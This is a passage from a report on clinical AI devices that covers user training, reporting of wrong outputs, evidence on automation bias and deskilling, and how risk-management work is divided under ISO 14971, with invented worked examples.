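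British sources seem to disagree about whether the law requires such training. Misra and colleagues call it a regulatory requirement for manufacturers and cite ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *General staff training and product-specific user training for digital healthcare technologies* finds no direct requirement in the UK's device regulations. But health and safety law obliges the hospital to provide training if the developer decides that users need it to use the device safely. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer first decides whether users need training and then supports that training. Neither position specifies what the training should contain, and Health Education England's interviewees knew of no standard that did.

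The manufacturer knows the model and its test results, while the hospital knows its patients and how the work is organised. Training written by only one of them will probably leave out something important.

### What a user has to know about the device

The table shows what device training might cover for software that moves head scans with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The details are invented.

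| What users need to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | Adults having a first head scan without contrast dye. Not children, and not patients who have recently had brain surgery |
| Error rates in this hospital | Misses 10% of bleeds. About one flag in three is right |
| Weak subgroups | Misses 30% of thin bleeds along the inside of the skull |
| Typical failures | Flags harmless calcium deposits as blood. Misses small bleeds close to bone |
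| What to check independently | Read every unflagged scan in full within an hour, looking first along the edge of the brain |
| How to work without it | Sort the queue by the urgency on the request form, and take calls from the emergency department |

The error rates taught to staff have to be local, because they depend on how common the condition is among the patients scanned. Suppose the software flags 90% of scans that show a bleed and correctly leaves 92% of the others unflagged. In a specialist centre where 15% of scans show a bleed, about two flags in three are right, and one unflagged scan in 53 has a missed bleed. In a smaller hospital where 4% of scans show a bleed, only about one flag in three is right, and one unflagged scan in 222 has a missed bleed. A radiologist moving from the first hospital to the second would find the flags much less reliable and might think the software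 was broken. The figures also change if the hospital changes the threshold, so a trainer can't copy them from the manufacturer's brochure. It helps to give them as counts, such as "one flag in three", because few people can work out a predictive value from a sensitivity and a specificity in their heads.

It is harder to teach staff which patient subgroups the device performs poorly on, because the manufacturer may not have measured its performance in them. The AI and Digital Regulations Service expects developers to supply information on performance in subgroups of the target population, along with the size and make-up of the datasets they used. If there is no figure for pregnant patients, for example, trainers should tell staff that nobody knows how well the device works on them, because staff may otherwise assume that it works normally.

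Staff learn a device's typical failures most easily from real examples. Misra and colleagues argue that clinicians don't need to know why an error arose if they can recognise its signs. For example, a radiologist can learn that the software confuses calcium with blood without knowing anything about neural networks. The examples should include misses, which clinicians seem to find harder to catch than false alarms. They should also include some correct outputs, because a course made up entirely of errors would teach staff to overrule the device too often.

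Instructions for checking an output should name the information that the clinician has and the device lacks, because "use your clinical judgement" gives staff little guidance. For head scans, that information might be last year's images or a note that the patient takes blood thinners. Health Education England adds that users should understand how the timing of the output affects their judgement.

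Users also have to be able to work without the device when it breaks down or somebody has suspended its use. A written fallback procedure is not enough if the staff on duty have never used it, so they need to practise it.

According to Health Education England's list, users should also know whom to contact with a question, how to record a decision made with the device's help, and what to do when its output contradicts their own view, including who settles the disagreement. The list includes liability and how to explain the device to patients. All of this can go out of date when the manufacturer releases a new version, so someone has to update the training each time.

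The AI and Digital Regulations Service suggests using surveys and written feedback to evaluate users' knowledge and confidence. These methods can show whether staff found the course clear, but they are little help in predicting whether staff will catch errors, since confidence is a poor guide to that. A test that includes some wrong device outputs, like the one a manufacturer should run before sale, would be more useful. Whether training improves the test results, and for how long, would need to be studied separately.

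### How training differs by role

In *Defining the archetypes*, Health Education England divides staff into five roles according to what they do with AI. The roles are not based on profession or seniority, and one person can hold several. For example, a radiologist might help to design a product, test it before her hospital adopts it and then use it every day.

| Role | Who they might be | What they do | Main subjects of further training |
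|---|---|---|---|
| Shapers | Regulators, national NHS leaders, guideline writers | Set policy and rules | Standards of evidence, limits of regulatory approval, liability |
| Drivers | Regional leaders, chief information officers, heads of service | Choose and fund devices, lead adoption | Questions to put to suppliers, staffing for monitoring, the risk of deskilling |
| Creators | Software engineers, data scientists, clinicians who help with design | Build and test devices | Methods of training and testing models, sources of bias, effects of design on decisions |
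| Embedders | Clinical safety officers, IT teams, clinical scientists | Install devices, check them locally, monitor them, train users | Local testing, audits, incident procedures, back-up arrangements |
| Users | Doctors, nurses, radiographers, administrative staff | Use devices in their work | The particular device, its likely errors, cognitive biases, talking to patients |

Health Education England expects the members of a team to have all the required knowledge for their area between them, so no one person needs all of it. The depth of knowledge each person needs also depends on the risk. A clerk whose software books appointments needs to know much less than a doctor whose software helps to choose a treatment.

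Under the scheme, embedders write and update the training for users, but interviewees thought embedders were among the scarcest people in the workforce. Misra and colleagues describe a similar shortage of "clinical champions", clinicians with deep knowledge of their own specialty and enough technical knowledge to work with engineers. Champions typically start work at least two years before a device comes into use. A hospital that buys a device before looking for someone to train staff will probably have to rely on the manufacturer's course.

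The scheme gives creators, embedders and users further teaching on cognitive biases, but not the leaders, whom it calls shapers and drivers. They learn instead how the organisation of work affects a device's usability and efficiency. Yet the head of a radiology department may decide how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour and whether anyone reads the unflagged ones in full. Those decisions could easily affect how many errors get through as much as the radiologists' training does. Leaders who rely on clinicians' checks to keep patients safe ought to know how often such checks fail.

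### What professional bodies ask for

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance asks hospitals, at a minimum, to define and document how users will receive a tool's documentation and training for their role. Staff should know where to find information about the tool and the hospital's AI policies. Hospitals should also decide which tools require training before use and which require it regularly. The guidance is deliberately general, and a hospital could currently meet the minimum with a course that never mentions the device's error rates. The two organisations plan more detailed "playbooks" and a voluntary certification programme.

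British professional bodies have concentrated on staffing and funding. In *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), the Society of Radiographers joined the Royal College of Radiologists and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine in calling for a properly trained and funded workforce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Artificial intelligence (AI)* advertises a September 2026 course on recognising bias and the limits of models, and an October workshop on putting radiology tools into use. These courses suit general literacy and the work of embedders, but a radiologist who has taken both still needs to learn the weaknesses of the software in her own department.

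The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), collected views on AI in healthcare from 761 people and organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In its summary (MHRA, 2026), healthcare professionals warned that a lack of AI-specific training could increase automation bias. Companies wanted training to extend to the people who govern the devices, including clinical safety officers, who have to interpret reports of problems. The respondents were interested enough to choose to take part, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many clinicians lack training.

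### What to do when an output looks wrong

The clinician's first duty is to protect the patient. If the clinician and the device disagree and delay could cause serious harm, the clinician should generally act as though the more dangerous possibility were true until the disagreement is resolved. For a suspected bleed on an unflagged scan, this means reading the scan immediately and calling the treating doctor. When the treatment is itself dangerous, the rule needs more care. A doctor who disagrees with software about whether to give a clot-dissolving drug should get an urgent second opinion rather than give the drug as a precaution.

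The clinician then makes the decision without the device. Rerunning the case in the hope of a more believable answer wastes time and may overwrite the original output. If the cause could affect other patients, such as a scanner that has started producing blurred images, staff should stop relying on the device for them too.

The clinician should then record the device's output, the time, what they found and why they departed from the output. A note such as "Software showed no bleed at 14:05; thin bright rim visible along the left side; neurosurgeon called" lets another radiologist check the reasoning, while "AI result disregarded" is of little use to a later investigator. Clinicians should write down the reason before they learn the outcome, because doubts are hard to remember accurately afterwards.

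Someone also has to preserve the input, the output, the software version and the threshold in force at the time of the error, because an investigator will want them. A new blood result or an overnight update can change what the screen shows, and the original may be hard to recover. Clinicians can't be expected to extract log files, but they can save a copy of the screen in the patient's record and ask the IT team to keep the rest.

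The clinician should then tell the person responsible for the device in the hospital, often a clinical safety officer, on the same day. This is urgent because, as Misra and colleagues point out, when many hospitals use the same device, one fault can harm patients across the whole system at once.

A central contact can also see patterns that individual clinicians can't. In the smaller hospital described earlier, the software misses four bleeds in every 1,000 scans. If the hospital does 50 head scans a day, that is an average of one miss every five days. Three misses in one day would happen by chance only about once in 870 days, so they would be a strong sign that something had changed. But if three different radiologists each saw one of the misses, the contact would see the pattern only if all three reported them.

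It makes sense for clinicians to tell the hospital about every suspected error, including those that did no harm. Reports outside the hospital can be limited to more serious problems, such as actual harm, a near miss that could have caused serious harm, or a device that performs worse than its manufacturer claims.

Finally, the clinician should learn how the case turned out, because a later scan or operation may show that the device was right. Clinicians who never find out can't tell the errors they caught from the correct outputs they overrode, and they may grow more confident in overruling the device without reason. Whoever investigates the report should also learn the outcome. The investigator will not hear about most of the wrong outputs that clinicians accepted, so a hospital that studies only the disagreements will overestimate the share of device errors its clinicians catch.

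### Where to report, and why clinicians often don't

In the UK, clinicians first report a device error through the hospital's own incident system. The national route is the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which many doctors know as the way to report side effects of medicines, but which also covers medical devices, including those that use AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives radiology and cancer departments step-by-step guidance on reporting. The College's case studies include misdiagnosis in children, an audit of software that detects pneumothorax, and the effects of updating the software or the scanner.

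In the United States, federal rules require a hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. For a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary and can be done through the FDA's MedWatch programme. Clinicians therefore need to tell the hospital promptly enough for it to meet the deadline.

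The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also recommend confidential reports to Patient Safety Organizations, which collect incidents from many hospitals under federal legal protection. Both want hospitals to include near misses, such as an unsafe recommendation or a large drop in performance after an update. Such reporting is especially useful for software that is not a regulated device, since the FDA's device reporting system may not cover it. The two organisations prefer voluntary reporting because they fear compulsory reporting would hold back innovation. Voluntary reports can reveal a new type of fault, but they can't be used to work out how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported.

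The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority, and requires member states to encourage and enable healthcare professionals to report suspected serious incidents. The form and address for these reports depend on the country. The regulation's definition of an incident includes use error due to a device's ergonomic features, so a doctor who accepted a wrong output because the screen was misleading may have an incident to report. Many doctors would probably consider this their own mistake and not report it.

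Healthcare professionals who responded to the MHRA said that staff report too few safety incidents of any kind, and that workload is an important reason. Reporting takes time at the end of a busy shift and does not help the patient whose care prompted it. Some respondents did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covered medical devices. Others asked for guidance on what to report, a fair request because every device is expected to make some errors. Staff may also not recognise a missed finding as an incident. If a radiologist finds a bleed that the software missed, nothing has gone wrong from the patient's point of view, and the radiologist may move on without reporting it.

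Lack of feedback probably discourages people from reporting incidents too. In December 2025, members of the National AI Commission, a group that advises MHRA, discussed how to tell clinicians more about what happens to the incidents they report. The commission's final recommendations appeared the following September in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The recommendations include improving the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN, a health technology news site. The government will respond separately.

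Without waiting for this, hospitals could put a "report a problem" button next to the device's output that fills in the patient, the time and the software version, so the clinician only has to add a sentence. They could also send each reporter a short reply once the outcome is known. Both address reasons that clinicians give, or probably have, for not reporting, though a button that is too easy to press might produce many reports of trivial disagreements.

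### A low score for a patient who looks ill

In an invented case, a nurse on a surgical ward finds a 64-year-old man grey, sweating and newly confused two days after bowel surgery. The hospital's software estimates each patient's chance of becoming critically ill within 24 hours and raises an alert at 10%. It puts his chance at 2%, so it raises no alert.

She learned in training how the software performs on this ward. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 become critically ill. The software flags 14 of them, along with 98 patients who stay well. Of the 888 patients with low scores, six become critically ill, which is less than 1%. That figure is an average over all patients with low scores, most of whom look fine, so it understates the risk for someone who looks as ill as this man. Suppose that, whatever their scores, half of the patients who are about to become critically ill look as bad as he does,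 compared with 1% of the others. Then, among the 888, about three patients who look this bad will become critically ill and about nine won't, so his chance is about one in four. Without the score it would have been about one in two, so the low score is evidence in his favour, but not nearly enough to justify leaving him.

She calls for help before she does anything with the software. While a colleague stays with the patient, she measures his vital signs and calculates his National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) by hand. NEWS2 gives points for abnormal measurements, and staff calculated it by hand to recognise deterioration before the ward had the software.

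| Measurement | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 24 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | New confusion | 3 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

A NEWS2 total of 7 or more warrants an emergency response. If the total had been low, she should still have asked a doctor to see him, because NEWS2 misses some patients too.

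On the phone, she gives the doctor the measurements and her concern before the software's score. If she began with "his score is 2%", the doctor might well decide that the patient could wait. If the doctor still wants to wait, she should call the critical care outreach team or a more senior doctor. In good training, she would have learned that she may do this and which number to call.

After the doctor arrives, she saves a copy of the screen, which shows that the score was based on measurements from 06:00. She then enters the new measurements, and the score rises to 31%. This suggests that the model works reasonably well and that the problem was the old data. If the score had stayed at 2%, she would have had more reason to suspect that the model performs poorly on patients like him. In the notes she records both scores, the times, his appearance, the NEWS2 total and her reason for calling.

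She then tells the clinical safety officer, who discovers that an overnight update broke the connection and that the software has not received measurements taken since 06:00 for 11 other patients. None of them had looked ill enough to make anyone question a low score. The officer asks the wards to calculate NEWS2 by hand until the IT team has repaired the connection. The officer also files an incident report, informs the manufacturer and, if the software is a medical device, submits a Yellow Card report.

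Two weeks later the officer tells the nurse that surgeons found a leak where they had joined the bowel, and that the IT team has repaired the connection. She would have been right to call even if the surgeons had found nothing. When a patient has a one-in-four chance of soon becoming critically ill, three out of four calls will turn out to be unnecessary.

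## Does training help clinicians catch errors, and does the skill last?

A course can teach staff a lot about a device without making them better at catching its errors. To test whether a course improves error detection, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who didn't, using both cases where the device is wrong and cases where it is right. Hardly any of the experiments described here do all of this, and the most informative one tested engineering students on a simulated spacecraft.

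### Warnings and lectures

The simplest form of training is to tell clinicians that the device can be wrong and that people tend to trust machines too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and beginners are prone to it. Training might still reduce the bias.

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is often cited as evidence that AI training doesn't protect doctors. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. Half received the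 recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so the loss was about twice as large in the three cases with wrong advice if the errors did not lower scores in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

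The trial shows that physicians can complete a fairly long course in AI and still follow wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez confirms. Untrained physicians might have lost more or fewer than 14 points. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the help the other group got from correct advice on the same three cases. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray, so the effect may be a different size for most medical devices.

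*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomised trial, with 60 licensed physicians. They too had all received AI training, so neither trial can isolate its effect.

A follow-up suggests that trained physicians still have room to improve. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from those of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came from an addition to the screen, which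 in ISO 14971's order of risk controls is closer to a protective measure than to training. The ratings will help less on cases that all the models get wrong.

Some teachers now add practice to the lecture. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard an introductory talk on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

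### Practice on cases where the machine fails

The idea of letting people experience a machine's failures before they rely on it comes from research on process control, the supervision of automated industrial systems. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared it directly with a warning. They asked 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could also check the readings themselves.

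The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The system developed ten faults during training. The aid detected all ten for half the students and missed two for the others. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in training |
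|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

This very large effect on omission errors shows how little the warning did by itself. The difference had nearly disappeared by the second miss, presumably because the warned students had learned the same lesson from the first. In a hospital, learning it that way could mean missing a patient's bleed, so it would be far better to teach it in a classroom.

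Experiencing the aid's misses in training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look any harder for faults when the aid gave no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust only the function that has failed them. A radiology course that shows only false marks may therefore do little to help readers find the cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

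Checking more was not always enough. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, so practice has to include interpreting evidence as well as gathering it.

These results may not apply to medicine. The participants were students new to the task, and they were trained and tested on the same day. A radiologist may not encounter a serious miss by a device until months after the course. Bahner and colleagues also didn't count how often the students rejected correct diagnoses. This matters because a few dramatic errors in a course could easily make clinicians distrust a device that is nearly always right. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They found that failures influenced people more than good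 performance did.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* nevertheless recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also recommends that clinicians first make an independent assessment, and pause when the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. These recommendations are sensible, but they are not the result of a trial.

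### Feedback, and knowing where a model is weak

Bahner's students had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute training unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. Some of the benefit may have come from this feedback.

A hospital could give clinicians feedback in the same way on how they rely on a device, after a set of cases with known answers. Suppose the device is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and a clinician corrects four of the ten but wrongly overrides six of the 90 correct outputs. She ends with 12 errors and a score of 88%, while a colleague who accepted every output would score 90%. If the hospital reports only the overall score, she may conclude that she should stop checking. The hospital could instead report how often she corrected wrong outputs and how often she overrode correct ones, and show her the cases, so that she can see which errors she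 missed and what misled her about the six correct outputs.

Feedback may not be enough. The participants in Choudhury's experiment learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and still accepted half of the wrong ones. People can learn that an answer was wrong without learning how to recognise the next wrong one. But all the participants got feedback, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it.

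An introductory session on where a particular model is weak could help with that, because clinicians would learn when to be suspicious. In the earlier signal detection table, the clinician who overrides very rarely leaves 94 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 100 for the device alone. Suppose 60 of the device's errors fall among 500 patients whom she can recognise, such as those with recent surgery. If she becomes readier to override the device for those patients only, catching 50% of its errors on them and wrongly overriding 2% of its correct outputs, the total falls to about 79. She is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but the total falls because she overrides more readily where errors are common.

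That is a calculation, and none of the trials described here tested such a session by itself. The session would not help clinicians catch errors outside the weak group, and the manufacturer or the hospital would first have to identify that group. Clinicians might also become less careful with other patients after the session. This would do little harm in the example, because the clinician already overrode the device very rarely for those patients, but it would do more harm if a clinician had been catching many errors among them.

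### Training in self-questioning

Another approach teaches clinicians to interrupt their own hasty judgements with routines called cognitive forcing strategies, such as asking "what else could this be?" before settling on a diagnosis. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested these strategies on 191 senior medical students in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), a study that did not involve AI.

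In a 90-minute seminar, 145 of the students learned about two biases: stopping the search after finding one problem, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. They practised on cases and received feedback. The other 46 students had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed the same computer-based cases.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
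| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Gave a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the cases without a second diagnosis, students in both groups were willing to keep looking after they had found one problem, but they often reported a second one that didn't exist. Urging them to search more would not help much, because they lacked the ability to tell when there was something to find.

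The trial has weaknesses. The researchers trained the first eight groups of students and used the next three as controls, instead of randomising them, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference much below 20 percentage points. The training was also brief, at one seminar. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors, who rely more on quick recognition, might benefit more than students.

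Later work gives little reason to expect this. O'Sullivan and Schofield, in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial with online cases from January 2017 to September 2018. In a 2020 review, Monash Health described what appears to be the same trial and reported that the tool had no measurable effect on bias overall, although interviews suggested that it improved the quality of participants' thinking. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concluded that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, but that helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small, consistent benefits.

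*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* offers some support for making courses on overseeing mammography software less about the psychology of automation bias and more about breast cancer. In its simulated breast-imaging cases, the odds of automation bias among residents with more radiology training were about a tenth of those among residents with less (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only 20 residents, who read written descriptions rather than images, and the more advanced ones may have differed in other ways too, so the true effect could well be much smaller.

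### Why oversight depends on unaided skill

A device can't help a clinician catch a finding that it has missed, so a clinician who loses the ability to do the task alone also loses much of the ability to oversee the device.

Routine results can hide this loss. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a growth in the bowel, and the software marks 850 of the growths. A doctor working alone would find 70% of all the growths, but only 40% of those the software misses, because they tend to be harder to see. If the doctor accepts all the correct marks, the doctor and software together find 910. Now suppose the doctor's ability falls by a fifth, reducing the two percentages to 56% and 32%. With the software, the total drops only from 910 to 898, which a department could easily attribute to chance. If the software breaks down, the doctor finds 560 growths instead of 700.

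Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on a device. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, distinguish it from "never-skilling", in which trainees start using AI before they have learned to do the task themselves. A study that compares doctors before and after AI was introduced can't detect never-skilling, because these trainees have no earlier performance to compare. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

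### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights suspicious tissue during colonoscopy. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, in the three months before and the three months after. They included only colonoscopies done without the software.

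Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these procedures. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Their detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth, within months. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small.

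Differences between the patients could also explain the lower detection rate. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. However, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that, once the software was introduced, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. This makes it less likely that doctors reserved the software for difficult or easy patients.

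However, random assignment within the later period can't rule out a change between the two periods. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it compares an autumn with a winter, and referrals, staffing or workload may have changed. It had no group of centres without AI to show such a trend. For these reasons, Sánchez considers the result an early signal.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully when it was off rather than lost skill, either because they had grown used to its help or because the procedure felt less important without it. This would harm patients just as much, but a reminder or a change in routine might correct it quickly, whereas doctors would need practice to regain lost skill. The study stopped after three months, so it can't show whether detection later recovered, held steady or kept falling.

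Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings a reassuring signal. But to refute the Polish result, a study has to measure detection with the software switched off, because doctors can improve every year with the software while getting worse without it.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians received a red alert when software called AI Consult found a serious problem in a visit. Over time, the clinicians who saw these alerts had fewer visits in which the software's first check produced a red alert. They seem to have learned from earlier alerts to avoid common mistakes before the software commented. But some may have learned only to write notes that didn't trigger an alert. The software was also still running, so the study didn't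 test how clinicians would perform without it.

The two results may be compatible. The colonoscopy software does part of the doctor's work by pointing to suspicious tissue while the doctor is still searching. AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already done, much as a teacher would. This difference suggests that software may preserve skill better when clinicians have to commit to a judgment first, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

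### Ways of keeping the skill

The most direct remedy is for clinicians to work regularly without the device. Sánchez suggests auditing clinicians' unaided competence but says the idea still needs testing. Nobody knows how many unaided sessions would be enough, and patients lose the device's benefit during them. At the detection rates in the colonoscopy trial described earlier, a department that switched the software off for one patient in ten would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

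For scans, clinicians can avoid this problem by recording an opinion before they see the device's output, and Amoei and colleagues want them to do so in every case. Liu and colleagues describe a similar rule for trainees, who explain their own reasoning to a supervisor before they look at the AI's recommendation. Recording an opinion first keeps clinicians in practice and shows how well they perform without the device. It doesn't suit colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to examine the bowel twice. Doctors could practise finding growths on recorded videos instead, but that doesn't exercise the skill of steering the instrument to see them.

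A second remedy is to seed the ordinary worklist with test cases that have known answers, including some with wrong device outputs. Without these cases, a reader who sees a real device error once a year has no chance to practise catching one, and the hospital can't measure whether she would. Suppose a department gives each of its ten readers two seeded errors a month. After a year it has 240 results, enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about 6 percentage points. Each reader has only 24 results, so the margin for an individual is about 20 points. The department can therefore use a year's results to judge whether its checks are working, but they are too imprecise to rank the staff.

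Seeded cases, like training examples, should include some correct outputs. They add work, and the hospital must make sure that a made-up case never leads to a real phone call or enters a real patient's record. They are practical for scans and laboratory images, but for a nurse responding to ward alerts, the nearest equivalent is a simulation.

The third remedy is periodic reassessment, which could consist of one test without the device and another with it, perhaps once a year and after every major update. The evidence does not establish how often to test. Bahner's students took their test on the same day as their training, and Sherbino's trained students were no better than the others after three weeks. Colonoscopy detection fell within three months, so if that fall was real, an annual test could come too late. Because reassessment only measures a problem, it will not protect patients unless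 the hospital gives clinicians who do badly time to practise and decides who will do their checking in the meantime.

Of the three, recording an opinion first seems the best place to start for devices that read images, since it keeps clinicians practising and takes only some of the reader's time, with no burden on the patient. Seeded cases are worth adding when a missed finding is dangerous and real misses are too rare to measure. These are judgements about plausible methods, because there is little evidence that any of them preserves the ability to catch a device's errors.

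### What a convincing trial would measure

A trial of oversight training has to measure both the share of device errors that clinicians catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Suppose a course raises the catch rate from 50% to 65% and the wrongful override rate from 2% to 4%. If the device is wrong 1% of the time, clinicians would correct 15 more errors in every 10,000 cases but introduce 198 more of their own. The course would look like a success if the trial measured only the catch rate. In signal detection terms, the clinicians have become barely better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and mainly more suspicious of the device.

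Two recent experiments show how easily this can happen, although they tested ways of presenting advice, not training. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. When the model's advice was correct, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it didn't. But when the advice was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% of the time without one.

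In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding detail and explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because participants became more willing to follow all advice, and the AI was right 75% of the time. They did not get better at recognising wrong advice. Over the whole experiment, they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Teaching them to be more suspicious would have raised both figures. Too little trust can also be the bigger problem. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring correct advice was a more frequent and more serious mistake than following wrong advice.

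The trial also needs an untrained group, which the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues lacked. The untrained clinicians should spend the same amount of time on other teaching, so that receiving attention can't by itself explain a difference between the groups. Randomising whole departments would be better than randomising individuals, because colleagues tell each other what they learned.

Such a trial would be manageable in size. For 80% power, each group would need about 170 wrong outputs to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%, and about 1,140 correct outputs to detect a rise in the wrongful override rate from 2% to 4%. Both numbers would need to be larger in practice, because decisions by the same clinician or in the same department tend to be alike. Studying missed findings and false alarms separately, as Bahner's results suggest researchers should, would roughly double the numbers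 needed.

The most important measurement should come some months after the course, during ordinary work, when clinicians are busy and have stopped thinking about the training. Researchers can insert test cases in which the device's output is known to be wrong. To identify correct outputs, they can follow real patients until the diagnosis is clear, including a sample of those whom both the clinician and the device considered healthy, since errors in that group would otherwise be missed. The trial should end with a set of cases that clinicians read without the device. If trained clinicians catch more errors after six months but have become worse at reading cases without the device, the benefit may not last.

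## How should data scientists, clinicians and engineers divide the work of risk management?

A manufacturer that counts on clinicians to catch a device's errors has to estimate how often the device will be wrong, how many errors they will notice and how much harm the rest will do. Data scientists can measure the error rate, but they usually need a doctor to judge the harm, and the doctor may not know which patients the test data left out. The manufacturer therefore needs people from several professions and has to settle who makes each decision.

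### What the standards ask for

ISO 14971 requires the people who carry out risk management to be competent. Where appropriate, they must have knowledge and experience of the particular device, its use, the technologies in it and risk management techniques. Earlier editions asked for qualifications instead. According to a consultant's article, *5 Key Changes in ISO 14971:2019*, competence means a combination of education, training, skills and experience relevant to the task. For example, a highly qualified senior radiologist may know little about how emergency doctors read X-rays at night.

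In the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, the specification on machine learning, ISO adds that the team's knowledge should span the device's life cycle. Its members should know in general terms what the training and test data contain, how good the data are and what they mean in clinical practice. The team should include people who understand:

- good machine learning practice and how developers build models
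- the computers and networks that will run the device, including their security
- simulation and the testing of algorithms
- software validation
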